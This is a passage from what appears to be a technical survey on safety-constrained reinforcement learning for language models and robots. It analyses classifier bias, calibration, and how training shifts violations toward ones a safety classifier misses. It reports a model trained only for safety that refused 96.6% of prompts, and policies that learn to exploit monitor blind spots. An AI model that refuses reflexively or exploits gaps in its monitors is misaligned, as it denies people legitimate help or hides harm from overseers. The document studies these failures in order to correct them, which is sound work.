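The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar result. Qwen researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 if a safety classifier passed both its reasoning and its answer, and 0 otherwise. An independent classifier then rated 100% of its test responses safe, up from 64.7%, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the researchers added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3% and 98.1% of responses still passed the independent classifier. The experiment had no cost limit, and the first reward did nothing to discourage refusals. Most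 of the test prompts were harmful, so many of the refusals were presumably appropriate. The model trained only for safety also did not refuse everything, since its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge hardly changed.

Classifier C never flags the bold answer, perhaps because the harm lies in a wrong dose and the classifier checks only for dangerous topics. It sometimes flags the careful and harmless answers, so the zero limit rules them out but allows the bold one. The best policy under this limit is therefore to answer boldly every time. This policy has a reward of 1, a measured violation rate of zero and a true violation rate of 20%.

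Measuring the true cost separately does not solve the problem if the penalty still comes from the classifier. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives an example with a safe action that earns a reward of 0 and an unsafe action that earns 1. A learned cost model predicts zero cost for both because its training data contained no example of the unsafe event. The real cost sets the multiplier, which rises after every update. The penalty is the multiplier times the predicted cost, so it stays at zero, and the policy remains unsafe while the multiplier grows without bound.

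Blind spots of this kind occur in deployed systems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a chat agent that takes food and drink orders and the automated check that passes or fails its test conversations. The check passed all of 100 conversations in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its notes and quality scores did not affect the final verdict, which depended only on crashes, empty replies and a few fixed rules. The count of 23 comes from a single analyst's review of one product, but the check's failure to flag any of the 100 conversations follows from how it was built.

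Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction formula can help when the measured violation rate is zero. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is then zero or negative, whatever the error rates are. Only an independent source of labels, such as human review, can show whether a policy that produces no flags is safe or commits violations that the classifier misses.

### Average scores above zero

Many classifiers return a probability instead of a yes or no, and the measured violation rate is then the average of these probabilities. This average is almost never zero, even for a perfectly safe policy.

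The reason lies in how classifiers calculate probabilities. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, describe a method that turns an ordinary language model into a classifier without further training. The prompt lists numbered options, such as "unsafe" and "safe". The method adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each option's number, giving a total s_k for option k, and then calculates

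P(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

A softmax classifier gives every option some probability because exponentials are always positive. If the logit for "unsafe" is 5 lower than that for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. If a thousand harmless responses all get this probability, their measured violation rate is 0.7%, and the policy can meet a lower limit only by finding responses that the classifier rates as even less likely to be unsafe.

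These small scores need not be mistakes. If a classifier gives many responses a score of 0.01 and 1 in 100 of them is unsafe, those scores are calibrated. A calibrated classifier must give a positive score to any response it is uncertain about, so its average score can be zero only if it is certain that every response is safe.

Rounding can make the measured violation rate zero when the true rate is not. The commercial classifier Jev returns probabilities to two decimal places, according to *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), so any probability below 0.005 comes back as 0.00. Even if Jev's unrounded probabilities were accurate, a policy could have a measured rate of zero while up to 5 in 1,000 of its responses were unsafe. A cut-off, such as flagging only scores above 0.5, makes a measured zero easier to reach but turns the scores back into yes-or-no verdicts, with misses and false positives.

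### How bias decides where the multiplier settles

The formula with fixed error rates is a special case of a simpler rule that uses the classifier's mean bias for a given policy, b = m − v. This definition covers probability scores as well as yes-or-no verdicts, and it lets error rates differ between policies.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) examines where the multiplier can settle when it is restricted to values from zero to a cap, λ_max. The usual update adds α(m − d) to the multiplier, so strictly between these bounds it stops changing only if m equals the limit d. It can also stay at zero if m ≤ d, or at λ_max if m ≥ d. Replacing m with v + b gives Han's Proposition 1.

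| State | Multiplier | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Between 0 and λ_max | m = d | v = d − b |
| Switched off | 0 | m ≤ d | v ≤ d − b |
| Saturated | λ_max | m ≥ d | v ≥ d − b |

Training therefore limits the true rate to d − b. In the example where a limit of d = 10% led to a true rate of 5.9%, the bias b at that rate is 4.1 percentage points.

Suppose the violation rate is limited to 10%. If the classifier overstates the rate by 16 points, the true rate would have to be −6% to meet the limit. No policy can achieve that, so the multiplier rises to its cap. If the classifier understates the rate by 15 points, a policy that is unsafe 20% of the time has a measured rate of 5%. The multiplier then falls to zero, and the constraint has no effect even though the true rate is twice the limit.

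With a limit of zero, the multiplier keeps rising unless the measured rate is exactly zero, because a measured rate is never negative. If every policy has a positive measured rate, as with classifier A and most probability scores, the multiplier rises until it reaches its cap.

Proposition 1 describes where the multiplier can settle, but it does not show that the multiplier will settle there. Shmueli and Shperberg prove similar conditions for a multiplier without a cap and state that these do not prove convergence. The proposition also depends on the classifier's bias b on the final policy's responses, which are not available before training. A developer can measure b on early responses and predict the outcome, but the prediction fails if b changes during training.

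*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) describes this problem in simulated control. Setting the multiplier from a learned estimate of future cost could prevent a safe policy from emerging because the estimate was biased, so the paper used the actual cost of each training episode instead. A simulator provides that number directly, but there is usually no such number for written answers.

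### Ranking and level

Constrained training depends on both the ranking and the level of a classifier's scores. GRPO compares several responses to one prompt, so the more harmful ones need to score higher. The multiplier update compares the average score with the limit, so that average needs to equal the true rate of harmful responses. A classifier can get the ranking right and the level wrong, or the reverse.

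Researchers usually test how well a classifier ranks responses. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the cost limit applies to their average. For example, four responses with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 have an average of 0.45. Cubing each score lowers the average to 0.24, and raising each to the power 0.3 increases it to 0.74. All three sets have the same AUROC because the order doesn't change, but with a limit of 0.5, the multiplier would fall for the first two sets and rise for the third.

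Ordinary reward learning can tolerate many errors because it depends mostly on how the rewards rank behaviour. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the average gap in advantage between good and bad answers when a grader with fixed error rates supplies GRPO's rewards. The gap is (TPR − FPR)/σ, where TPR and FPR are the grader's true and false positive rates and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training favours good answers as long as TPR exceeds FPR, though it is slower when the grader is poor.

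*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports similar results from experiments that deliberately reversed some of the pass-or-fail verdicts used as rewards. With 5% of verdicts wrong in each direction, the model reached a peak score of 0.892 on unit tests, which check whether a program works. With 30% wrong, it still reached 0.869. However, each setting had essentially one random seed. The model also scored 0.781 when half of the verdicts were wrong in each direction and therefore carried no information, which suggests that much of the performance did not depend on the verdicts. The contrast with a cost limit is still large. If a safety classifier wrongly flags 30% of safe responses and correctly flags more than 30% of unsafe ones, every limit below 30% is infeasible.

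A classifier's level can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with safety. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) notes that probabilities read from a language model's answer labels depend on the wording of the options and their order. Good calibration on one set of texts also may not carry over to another. Li and Wagle tested their method with a frozen Qwen3.5-4B model on 231 general decision questions and found a respectable average gap of about 6 percentage points between its stated confidence and its accuracy. When Han used the same method and model to detect refusals, it overstated their frequency by 16 percentage points.

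### A calibrated limit on a vision-language model

Han's experiments show what this bias does to training. They used Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters that answers questions about images. The goal was for it to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. In some of the harmful requests, the text asks for detailed steps to perform "this activity", and the activity appears only in the picture.

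A scorer estimated the probability that each response to a harmful request provided real help. For each response to a harmless request, it estimated the probability that the response was a refusal and the probability that it was useful. The basic reward was already higher for low harm and useful answers. Han also limited the average harm score on harmful prompts and the average refusal score on harmless prompts to 10% each, with a separate multiplier for each limit. Training lasted 80 updates, each with eight prompts and four responses per prompt. The main scorer was Qwen3.5-4B with Li and Wagle's method. A larger model, Qwen3.8-Max, evaluated the results but was not used to compute rewards.

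The scorer ranked harmful responses well, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.90. But on held-out responses to harmless training prompts, its average refusal score was 0.18, while the judge counted only 2% as refusals. This bias of 0.16 lowered the enforced limit on the refusal rate from 0.10 to −0.06, so by Proposition 1 the multiplier should rise to its cap of 10. It rose throughout training but reached only 1.5 to 3.0. With a step size of 0.5, a constant excess of 0.08 would add only 0.04 per update, so reaching 10 would have taken about 250 updates.

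Training penalised the model more and more for refusing, even though it rarely refused harmless requests. This worked against the harm limit because the penalty also discouraged the model from refusing harmful requests. In the table, harm is the share of responses that the judge labelled harmful on about 1,030 attacks not used in training, averaged over three random seeds.

| How training scaled reward and cost | No limits | Limits with raw scores | Limits with calibrated scores |
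|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Not scaled | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |

Han used these two methods because GRPO's usual scaling can cancel the multiplier. In both rows, adding limits with raw scores reduced harm by little more than one percentage point. Calibrating the scores more than tripled that reduction.

To calibrate the scores, Han collected responses from a training run without limits, had the judge label them, and fitted an isotonic map. Isotonic regression sorts the labelled responses by score and replaces each score with the share of violations among responses with similar scores. It merges neighbouring groups where needed, so that a response with a higher original score never gets a lower calibrated score. About 200 labels for each question reduced the bias to roughly 0.01.

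An isotonic map rises in steps, so it gives many different scores the same value and loses their order. Han therefore used calibrated scores for the limits and penalties but kept the raw scores in the basic reward. Using calibrated scores in the basic reward as well raised harm from 5.7% to 7.0% in a test with Jev as the scorer, though that comparison used only one seed.

With calibrated scores, the refusal multiplier stayed at about zero. Compared with standard GRPO, the three runs removed 168 harmful responses and added 40, and harm was lower in every seed. Harm also fell on HADES, a set of attacks that hide their intent in specially optimised images, which Han had not used for training or calibration. It was 28.9% with no limits, 23.6% with raw scores and 12.8% with calibrated ones. The model refused harmless questions somewhat more often. On 100 such test questions, it refused an average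 of 1.3% without limits, 2.7% with raw scores and 4.0% with calibrated ones. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm just as far, to 5.0%, but it then refused 25% of the harmless questions.

A developer might instead leave the scores uncalibrated and raise the refusal limit from 0.10 to 0.26 to offset the bias of 0.16. Han tried this in a single run without scaling. The refusal multiplier fell to zero, as Proposition 1 predicts, but harm was 9.5%, compared with 7.1% when both scores were calibrated. Part of the difference may come from the harm score, whose bias averaged only −0.02 over a whole run but was −0.24 early on, when the harm multiplier most needed to rise. Shifting a limit by a constant cannot correct a bias that changes with the policy.

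The calibrated runs do not quite show a settled multiplier. In the one run for which Han had every training response judged, the harm rate over the last 20 updates was 3.2%, below the limit of 10%. The calibrated estimates were within 3 percentage points of the judge's rates, so the measured rate was also well below the limit, and the multiplier was presumably still falling when training stopped.

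### Distorting the scores on purpose

Han transformed the scores of the other scorer, Jev, without changing their order, to separate the effect of score level from that of ranking more directly. The transformed scores affected only the limits and penalties, so the basic reward stayed the same. The multipliers in the table are from one seed, and harm is averaged over three seeds.

| Scores used for the limits | Final harm multiplier | Final refusal multiplier | Held-out harm |
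|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated, p^0.3 | 10 | 10 | 7.1% |
| Unchanged | 1.42 | 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Isotonic map | 1.84 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Deflated, p³ | 0 | 0 | 12.2% |

Inflated scores drove both multipliers to the cap, and deflated scores switched both off. All three seeds ended in the same state for every row. This strongly supports Proposition 1, because the ranking had not changed. With deflated scores, harm was no lower than the 11.0% average in the runs without limits.

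Saturation did not make this model less safe, since harm was slightly lower with inflated scores than with unchanged ones. The cap happened to balance the two penalties reasonably well, as a lucky choice of fixed weight would. A different cap could have led to a different result, and the developer could not have predicted that result from the 10% limit.

Han then varied the harm limit, using Jev's raw scores, whose harm bias was only about −0.03.

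| Harm limit | Final harm multiplier | Measured harm late in training | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 0 | 15% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 1.42 | 12% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 3.78 | 9% | 6.5% |

A stricter limit produced a safer model, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at 2% to 3% under all three limits. The 20% limit had almost no effect on final harm. Its multiplier rose as high as 0.98 but fell once the model met the limit, and was back at zero from update 53. The 5% limit had not taken full effect after 80 updates, when measured harm was still 9% and the multiplier was still rising. Han reports that this limit does settle in a run of 120 updates.

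Each row of this sweep is a single run, and runs vary a good deal. With a limit of 10%, harm in the three seeds was 5.1%, 7.6% and 9.8%, and the last is almost the same as without a limit. The difference between 7.6% harm at a limit of 10% and 6.5% at a limit of 5% is too small to show by itself that the lower limit is safer.

Setting a limit spared Han from guessing a penalty weight. With the harm multiplier fixed at 1.42, its final value in the run with a 10% limit, harm was 12.0%. With the multiplier fixed at 2, its peak in that run, and a small fixed penalty for refusals, harm was 8.1%. The final multiplier alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the weight needed from the start. The weight also did not carry over to the other scorer, where fixing it at 2 gave 9.7% harm, compared with 7.1% for the calibrated limit.

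### Calibrating to an imperfect judge

Calibration fits a scorer's outputs to its labels. Han's labels came from another language model, so the calibrated scores match the harm rate in that judge's labels, and the judge also makes mistakes.

One person labelled 200 responses without seeing the verdicts of two automated judges. One of the judges, Qwen3.8-Max, had caught 72% of the responses that the annotator considered harmful, and the annotator agreed with 81% of its harmful verdicts. Its missed harms and false alarms partly cancelled out. When the sample was weighted to represent all the test responses, the judge's harm rate was 9.9% and the annotator's was 11.2%.

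The second automated judge could see the images, and it was much stricter. The table compares its verdicts with those of Qwen3.8-Max and with Han's estimate of what the annotator would have found. The figures come from a training run with one seed, without scaling and with limits of 10%.

| Who judges harm | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, text only | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Human annotator (estimated) | 13.6% | 8.2% |
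| Judge that sees the images | 20.8% | 12.6% |

All three rate the model as safer after calibration, but two put its harm rate below 10% and the third puts it above, so whether the model meets a 10% limit depends on which one is used. The annotator agreed with Qwen3.8-Max more often, but one person's labels on 200 responses cannot settle the true rate.

The choice of labels for the calibration mattered less. When Han fitted the map to labels from a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, average harm was 6.6% instead of 6.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes it less likely that the improvement came only from training towards the judge that scored the results.

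The evidence is narrow. The paper has one named author, and an AI research agent wrote and ran the code under human direction. The policy was far smaller than most models today. When Han tried a policy with 8 billion parameters, it already met the limit and needed no correction from the calibrated controller, but using raw scores increased harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

Han tested no limit below 5%, so the experiments don't directly show whether a limit of zero can be met. The annotator's labels suggest that it couldn't be met with this judge. The judge called about 1.9% of the weighted responses harmful when the annotator did not, which implies a false-positive rate of roughly 2%. If that rate held, the judge would call about 2% of even a perfectly safe model's responses harmful, and a scorer calibrated perfectly to the judge would give the same rate.

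The bias left after calibration also matters more as the limit gets lower. Under a limit of 10%, a bias of 0.01 in either direction changes the enforced rate to 9% or 11%, which few developers would notice. Under a limit of zero, a bias of +0.01 keeps the multiplier rising even when the model is perfectly safe, and a bias of −0.01 can let through one harmful response in a hundred while the measured rate is zero.

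## How training against a classifier increases missed violations

The formulas that correct for a biased classifier assume that its error rates stay the same as the policy changes. Training tends to break that assumption because it penalises the violations that the classifier flags but not those it misses, so missed violations make up a growing share of those that remain. Even if the classifier itself doesn't change, it may go from catching 90% of violations before training to catching fewer than half afterwards.

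### A worked example

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe. The classifier flags 90 of these and misses 10, so its miss rate is 10%. For simplicity, assume it never flags a safe response. Training then replaces nine tenths of the flagged kind with safe responses, which leaves 9, but the 10 that the classifier missed remain. The model now writes 19 unsafe responses per thousand, and the classifier misses 10 of them, so its miss rate has risen to 53%.

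The true violation rate has fallen from 10% to 1.9%, so the model is much safer. But the measured rate is 0.9%, less than half the true rate. A developer who corrects for missed violations by dividing the measured rate by the old detection rate of 90% gets 1.0%, which is still far too low.

The example assumes that training does not affect the missed kind. The table shows what happens if it does.

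| Missed violations after training | Measured rate | True rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by nine tenths, to 1 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Halve, to 5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 36% |
| Stay at 10 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 53% |
| Double, to 20 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 69% |
| Grow tenfold, to 100 | 0.9% | 10.9% | 92% |

The measured rate is the same in every row, so a developer cannot tell from it which row applies. The miss rate rises whenever training removes flagged violations faster than missed ones. The first row is possible because flagged and missed violations are often alike. A model that learns to refuse a flagged request for a weapon may also refuse a similar request whose answer the classifier would have passed. The model is less safe than before training only in the last row.

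### When missed violations become more common

For missed violations to grow in number, and not just as a share of the total, more has to be true. The argument has three premises:

1. The classifier passes some unsafe behaviour.
2. Some of that behaviour earns more reward than the safe alternatives.
3. The policy produces it often enough during training for the reward to reinforce it.

If all three hold, then a tighter limit suppresses the flagged behaviour and moves some of its probability to the missed behaviour.

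The earlier formula for a policy penalised with weight β for moving away from a reference model gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It multiplies each response's reference probability by exp((r − λc)/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that 90% of the reference model's responses are safe, 9% are unsafe and flagged, and 1% are unsafe and missed. Safe responses get a reward of 0 and unsafe responses get g. Missed responses have a measured cost of zero, so the multiplier λ penalises only flagged responses.

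| g/β | All violations, no limit | Missed violations, no limit | Missed violations, zero limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 23% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 45% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 86% | 8.6% | 38% |

A zero limit, which here requires an infinite multiplier, leaves only the violations that the classifier misses. The measured violation rate is therefore zero in every row, and the last column is also the true violation rate. In the bottom row, the limit lowers the true rate from 86% without a limit to 38%, but it more than quadruples the missed violations. The resulting true rate is nearly four times the reference model's.

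The ratio of missed violations to safe responses is (0.01/0.9) × exp(g/β), which does not contain λ, so tightening the limit does not change it. Tightening moves probability from flagged responses to missed violations and safe responses, in proportion to the probability each already has. Missed violations therefore gain a lot of probability only if reward has already made them common compared with safe responses.

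The top row is the case where the second premise fails. A classifier might miss insults in an unfamiliar dialect, but if insults earn no extra reward, training does not push the model to produce more of them. The premise often holds for robots, because driving through a hazard is quicker than going round it. It also often holds for language models, when a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores as more helpful than a refusal.

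The third premise depends on how many responses are sampled during training. Each of Han's runs on the vision-language model had 80 updates with 32 responses each, or 2,560 responses in total. A missed violation with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear two or three times in such a run. One with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of appearing, unless training first made it more likely by reinforcing similar responses. A longer run would be more likely to sample such rare behaviour.

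A larger β also weakens the effect, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Doubling β halves g/β, which lowers the true rate under a zero limit from 38% to 7.6% in the bottom row. However, a larger β reduces reward, because it also discourages useful changes.

### When the cost model predicts no cost

Even if a developer can measure the real cost, using it to set the multiplier can fail to correct these errors. In Shmueli and Shperberg's example, the multiplier rises without end but the policy stays unsafe, because the cost model predicts zero cost for both the safe and the unsafe action.

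Using the real cost to set the multiplier does correct a simpler error. If the cost model predicts half the true cost of every action, doubling the multiplier cancels the error. Shmueli and Shperberg's method doesn't need this adjustment, because it standardises the predicted costs before applying the multiplier. But a multiplier only scales the differences between predicted costs, so it has no effect where the model predicts no difference.

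Shmueli and Shperberg also work out when a low predicted cost guarantees a low real one. Their agents learn inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts both what will happen next and what it will cost. The guarantee needs two error bounds. The first, ε_c, bounds the average error in the predicted cost of a step. The second, ε_P, bounds the average error in the predicted next state, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the real system and the model give to any one event. If costs lie in a range of width c_max, then over H steps the real and predicted discounted costs differ by at most

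Δ = ε_c × Σ γ^t + c_max × ε_P × Σ tγ^t,

where both sums run from t = 0 to H − 1. A policy is therefore sure to meet a limit b if its predicted cost is at most b − Δ.

The example has only one step, so Δ equals ε_c. The model predicts a cost of 0 for the policy's action and misses a cost of 1, so ε_c is at least 1. Certifying a limit of zero would require a predicted cost of −1 or less, so the policy correctly fails the condition. However, only someone who already knows about the missed cost can calculate ε_c.

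With the settings in their experiments, γ = 0.99 and H = 14, the margin Δ is 13.1ε_c + 83.2c_max ε_P. Errors about the next state have a larger coefficient because they affect every later step. Once ε_P is above 0.16, Δ exceeds the largest gap any model could produce, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The best bound on ε_P that Shmueli and Shperberg could get from their training data was above 1, which is uninformative because ε_P cannot exceed 1.

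Predicted and real costs could still be compared directly, and the world model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. The tasks included a running robot with a speed limit and StarCraft battles in which each lost unit has a cost of 1. In a battle between two teams of eight, with a limit of zero losses, the predicted cost was about a third too low.

We would expect this pattern if training had steered the policies towards situations where the model underestimates cost, but the pattern does not prove that this happened. The runs come from only a few tasks, and the paper does not compare the gap before and after training. On the StarCraft task, errors in the predicted cost of the recorded steps accounted for less than 1% of the real cost, so most of the gap must have come from the model wrongly predicting what would happen next. Shmueli and Shperberg did not measure how often the model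 misses a lost unit, and they list this as an open question.

In the same battle, when the multiplier was set from predicted cost, it reached 0.22 and the team's average cost was 2.49 per battle. When it was set from real cost, it reached 0.54 and the average cost was 2.05. The team won 95% of its battles either way. The difference in cost is within the variation between runs, but the smaller multiplier is consistent with a model that understates cost. A fixed weight of 1 gave a slightly lower cost than either, 1.75, so the learned multiplier was also rising too slowly.

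### Errors that cause caution and errors that cause violations

Some errors in a safety signal do not lead to violations. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of error in a task where a point must reach a goal without entering a forbidden disc or leaving a square. A planner, rather than a trained policy, chooses the point's moves. It samples 1,200 short plans, keeps the best 24 that satisfy the constraints, samples new plans similar to those, and repeats. It checks each plan by its margin, which is the point's distance from the forbidden area, counted as negative inside that area.

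| What the planner uses | Nearest approach to the goal | Smallest margin from the disc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0.21 | −0.85 | Arrives, but crosses the disc |
| Exact margins | 0.23 | 0.67 | Arrives safely |
| Learned margins | 0.23 | 0.68 | Arrives safely |
| Margins learned from half of the area | 3.31 | 0.61 | Stops short |
| Exact margins plus random errors | 3.94 | 1.00 | Stops short |
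| Exact margins, wrong model of motion | 0.23 | −0.27 | Arrives, with violations in 3 of 5 runs |

The random errors had a standard deviation of 0.35. They probably made the planner more cautious because it scores a plan by its worst step. A plan has eight steps, and the lowest of eight such errors averages about −0.5, so a plan has to stay about 0.5 further from the disc to look safe. If the errors change at each check, the planner also has no fixed gap to exploit. A trained classifier, by contrast, makes the same mistake about the same response every time, so that response can be reinforced over thousands of training updates.

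The margins learned from half of the area happened to err towards danger in the other half. Another network could have erred the other way, and five runs on one small map are too few to show which is more common. The motion model, whose speed was wrong by 80%, was dangerous because the planner correctly checked a path that the point then did not follow. This fits Shmueli and Shperberg's finding that most of their gap came from wrong predictions of the future.

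In a harder task, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues had a robot push a block to a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying in a lane. Only a narrow set of paths did all three. When avoiding the obstacle had priority over staying in the lane, the robot hit the obstacle in 0.5% of steps with exact information and in 10.4% with dynamics and margins learned from images. When staying in the lane had priority, the robot left the lane in 10.3% of steps with exact information and in 3.2% with the learned dynamics and margins. The planner settings also differed between the experiments with exact information and those with learned dynamics and margins, so the learning may not explain either change.

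A single safety model can make both kinds of error at once. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots only on recordings. Their "hazard critic", a network, predicts whether a violation will follow an action even if the robot then behaves as safely as possible. At each step, the policy proposes 16 actions, the critic rejects those it predicts to be unsafe, and the robot takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If the critic rejects all 16, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard.

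Missed violations can be expected to do the most damage when an agent chooses the highest-reward action that passes. Keswani and colleagues compared the critic's verdict on each action taken with what happened in the rest of the episode. They count an action judged safe as a positive, so they call an unsafe action that the critic passed a "false positive". The table uses the terms of the earlier sections instead.

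| Task | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Share of passed steps that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneRun | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| AntCircle | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |
| CarCircle | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| SwimmerVelocity | No violations | 20.3% | 100% |
| AntVelocity | No violations | 9.2% | 100% |

These rates suggest that about 13% of the steps in DroneRun were unsafe, while the critic flagged about 38%. The critic greatly overestimated the danger on average but still missed a quarter of the unsafe steps. A developer who saw only the measured rate would conclude that the critic was too strict.

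These rates come only from trained policies, so they do not show that training raised them. They also partly reflect later behaviour, since a safe action can count as unsafe because the robot makes a mistake ten steps later. The CarCircle figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, which report an average cost of 0.00 for that task, so the two may come from different runs.

Another of the paper's experiments counts against the selection argument, at least in this setting. If the highest-reward action that passes were usually a missed violation, giving the critic more candidate actions to choose from should increase the real cost. On a hopping robot, the cost fell from 40% of the limit with one candidate to 23% with four and zero with 16 or 64. On a walking robot, it fell from 50% with one candidate to 31% with 64. On three other tasks, it was zero for every number of candidates.

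The likely reason is that all the candidates resemble the recorded behaviour. For a recorded action a that the critic passes, training moves the policy's action â towards the minimum of

‖a − â‖² − w × (predicted reward of â),

where w is a weight. Keswani and colleagues prove that this minimum is at most wL/2 away from the recorded action, where L is the steepest slope of the predicted reward. A larger w allows the policy to move further from actions that the recordings show to be safe. The bound covers the target used in training and not the actions that the robot proposes later.

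They also retrained the policy on only the 20% of recordings with the lowest cost, which gave the critic fewer violations to learn from. The cost stayed at zero on all three tasks. The normalised return fell from 0.83 to 0.27 for the hopping robot and from 0.81 to 0.46 for a four-legged one, but hardly changed for the third. Having too few examples of violations therefore reduced reward here without reducing safety. However, the policy was also imitating safer recordings than before, which may have hidden any violations the critic newly missed.

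### Checking with an independent judge

Researchers have studied the same problem with learned rewards, where it is called over-optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained language models against an imperfect reward model and scored the results with a stronger one. Past a certain point, further training lowered the scores that the stronger model gave. A cost model is also a learned score, so its predictions could become unreliable in the same way.

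Evaluating the trained policy with the same cost model used in training cannot reveal an increase in missed violations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), for example, plots responses to test prompts by their scores from the paper's own trained cost and reward models, and counts a response as harmful if its cost is above zero. This plot shows whether training met the measured limit on new prompts, but any harmful response that the cost model misses appears on the safe side.

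Two results from earlier sections include judges other than the classifier used in training, and they support different conclusions. In the comparison by Peng and colleagues, Safe RLHF cut Alpaca-7B's unsafe responses by a factor of six according to the cost model used in training, but only by about a third according to GPT-4o. An increase in missed violations would produce this gap, but so would the difference between the prompts used in the two evaluations.

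Han's results suggest a smaller effect. Calibrating the scores lowered harm by 44% as measured by the judge that supplied the labels, and by 39% as measured by a separate judge that had access to the images. If the calibrated run had mainly replaced harm that the first judge detects with harm that it misses, the harm measured by the second judge should have fallen much less. This is one run of 80 updates on a small model, and longer training could give a different result.

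A direct test would track the miss rate during training by having an independent judge label samples of the responses that the classifier passes. The miss rate could rise because the policy produces more missed violations or only because it produces fewer flagged ones, so the test would also measure the number of missed violations per thousand responses.

Retraining the classifier on the same labels removes the first premise for the violations those labels reveal. In the worked example, the trained model produces 9 flagged and 10 missed violations per thousand responses. If the retrained classifier catches 9 of those 10, and another round of training again removes nine tenths of flagged violations, the 18 flagged violations fall to about 1.8 and one missed violation remains. The true rate then drops from 1.9% to about 0.28%. With the old classifier, further training would not bring the rate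 below 1% unless missed violations also declined.

Finding the missed violations takes a lot of labelling. After the first round, the classifier passes 991 of every thousand responses, and only 10 of those are unsafe, so a developer would have to label about 5,000 passed responses to find 50 missed violations. Labelling only the flagged responses would take far less work but would reveal no missed violations. After the second round, only about one passed response in a thousand is unsafe, so finding another 50 would take about 50,000 labels.

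## Cost models learned from labels, and the effect of label errors

When no exact cost exists, developers train a cost model on judgements from people or programs. The question they ask the labeller affects which mistakes the model makes.

| What the labeller is asked | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|
| Which of these two is safer? | Whether either of them is safe |
| Did anything unsafe happen in this stretch? | Which step was at fault |
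| Has the episode stayed within acceptable bounds so far? | How much each step contributed, and where the limit lies |
| Is this response safe? | How bad an unsafe response is |
| How unsafe is it, on this scale? | Whether twice the score means twice the harm |

Training has to fill these gaps somehow. Some ways of doing so tend to understate the true cost, and others tend to overstate it.

### Comparisons and the missing zero

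People often find it easier to say which of two things is worse than to put a number on either. The usual way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. If Ĉ_1 and Ĉ_2 are the learned costs of two cases, the model gives the probability that a labeller finds the first one safer as

σ(Ĉ_2 − Ĉ_1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When the labeller chooses the first, the training loss is −log σ(Ĉ_2 − Ĉ_1), which falls as the second cost rises above the first. The probability of that choice depends only on the difference between the costs, so it is 88% for costs of 1 and 3, −3 and −1, or 101 and 103. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine where "unsafe" begins, and a cost limit has no meaning without a fixed zero.

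Safe RLHF sets the zero point of its cost scale by adding a second loss based on safe/unsafe labels. This loss is −log σ(−Ĉ) for a safe response and −log σ(Ĉ) for an unsafe one, where Ĉ is the learned cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* points out that this is equivalent to adding a comparison between each response and an imaginary one that lies exactly on the limit, with a cost of zero.

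*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the comparisons can outweigh these labels, because k responses have k(k − 1)/2 possible comparisons but only k labels. The model may therefore give a safe response a cost above zero merely because it is less safe than the others.

Comparisons can push a safe response's learned cost above zero, but this error may be temporary. Suppose all five responses are safe, all start with a learned cost of zero, and every comparison and label has equal weight. The least safe response takes part in four comparisons, each of which pushes its cost up with a force of 0.5. Its label pushes the cost down with a force of 0.5, so at first the cost rises above zero. The comparisons push less as the five costs spread out. Once neighbouring costs are 1 apart, the four comparisons push up with a combined force of about 0.45, while the label pushes down with more than 0.5. A flexible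 enough model would eventually find costs such as −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, which satisfy every comparison and label. The error persists if training stops early or if the model cannot tell the responses apart well enough. It is less of a concern when each prompt has only two responses, since there is then only one comparison for every two labels.

### Labelling each response as safe or unsafe

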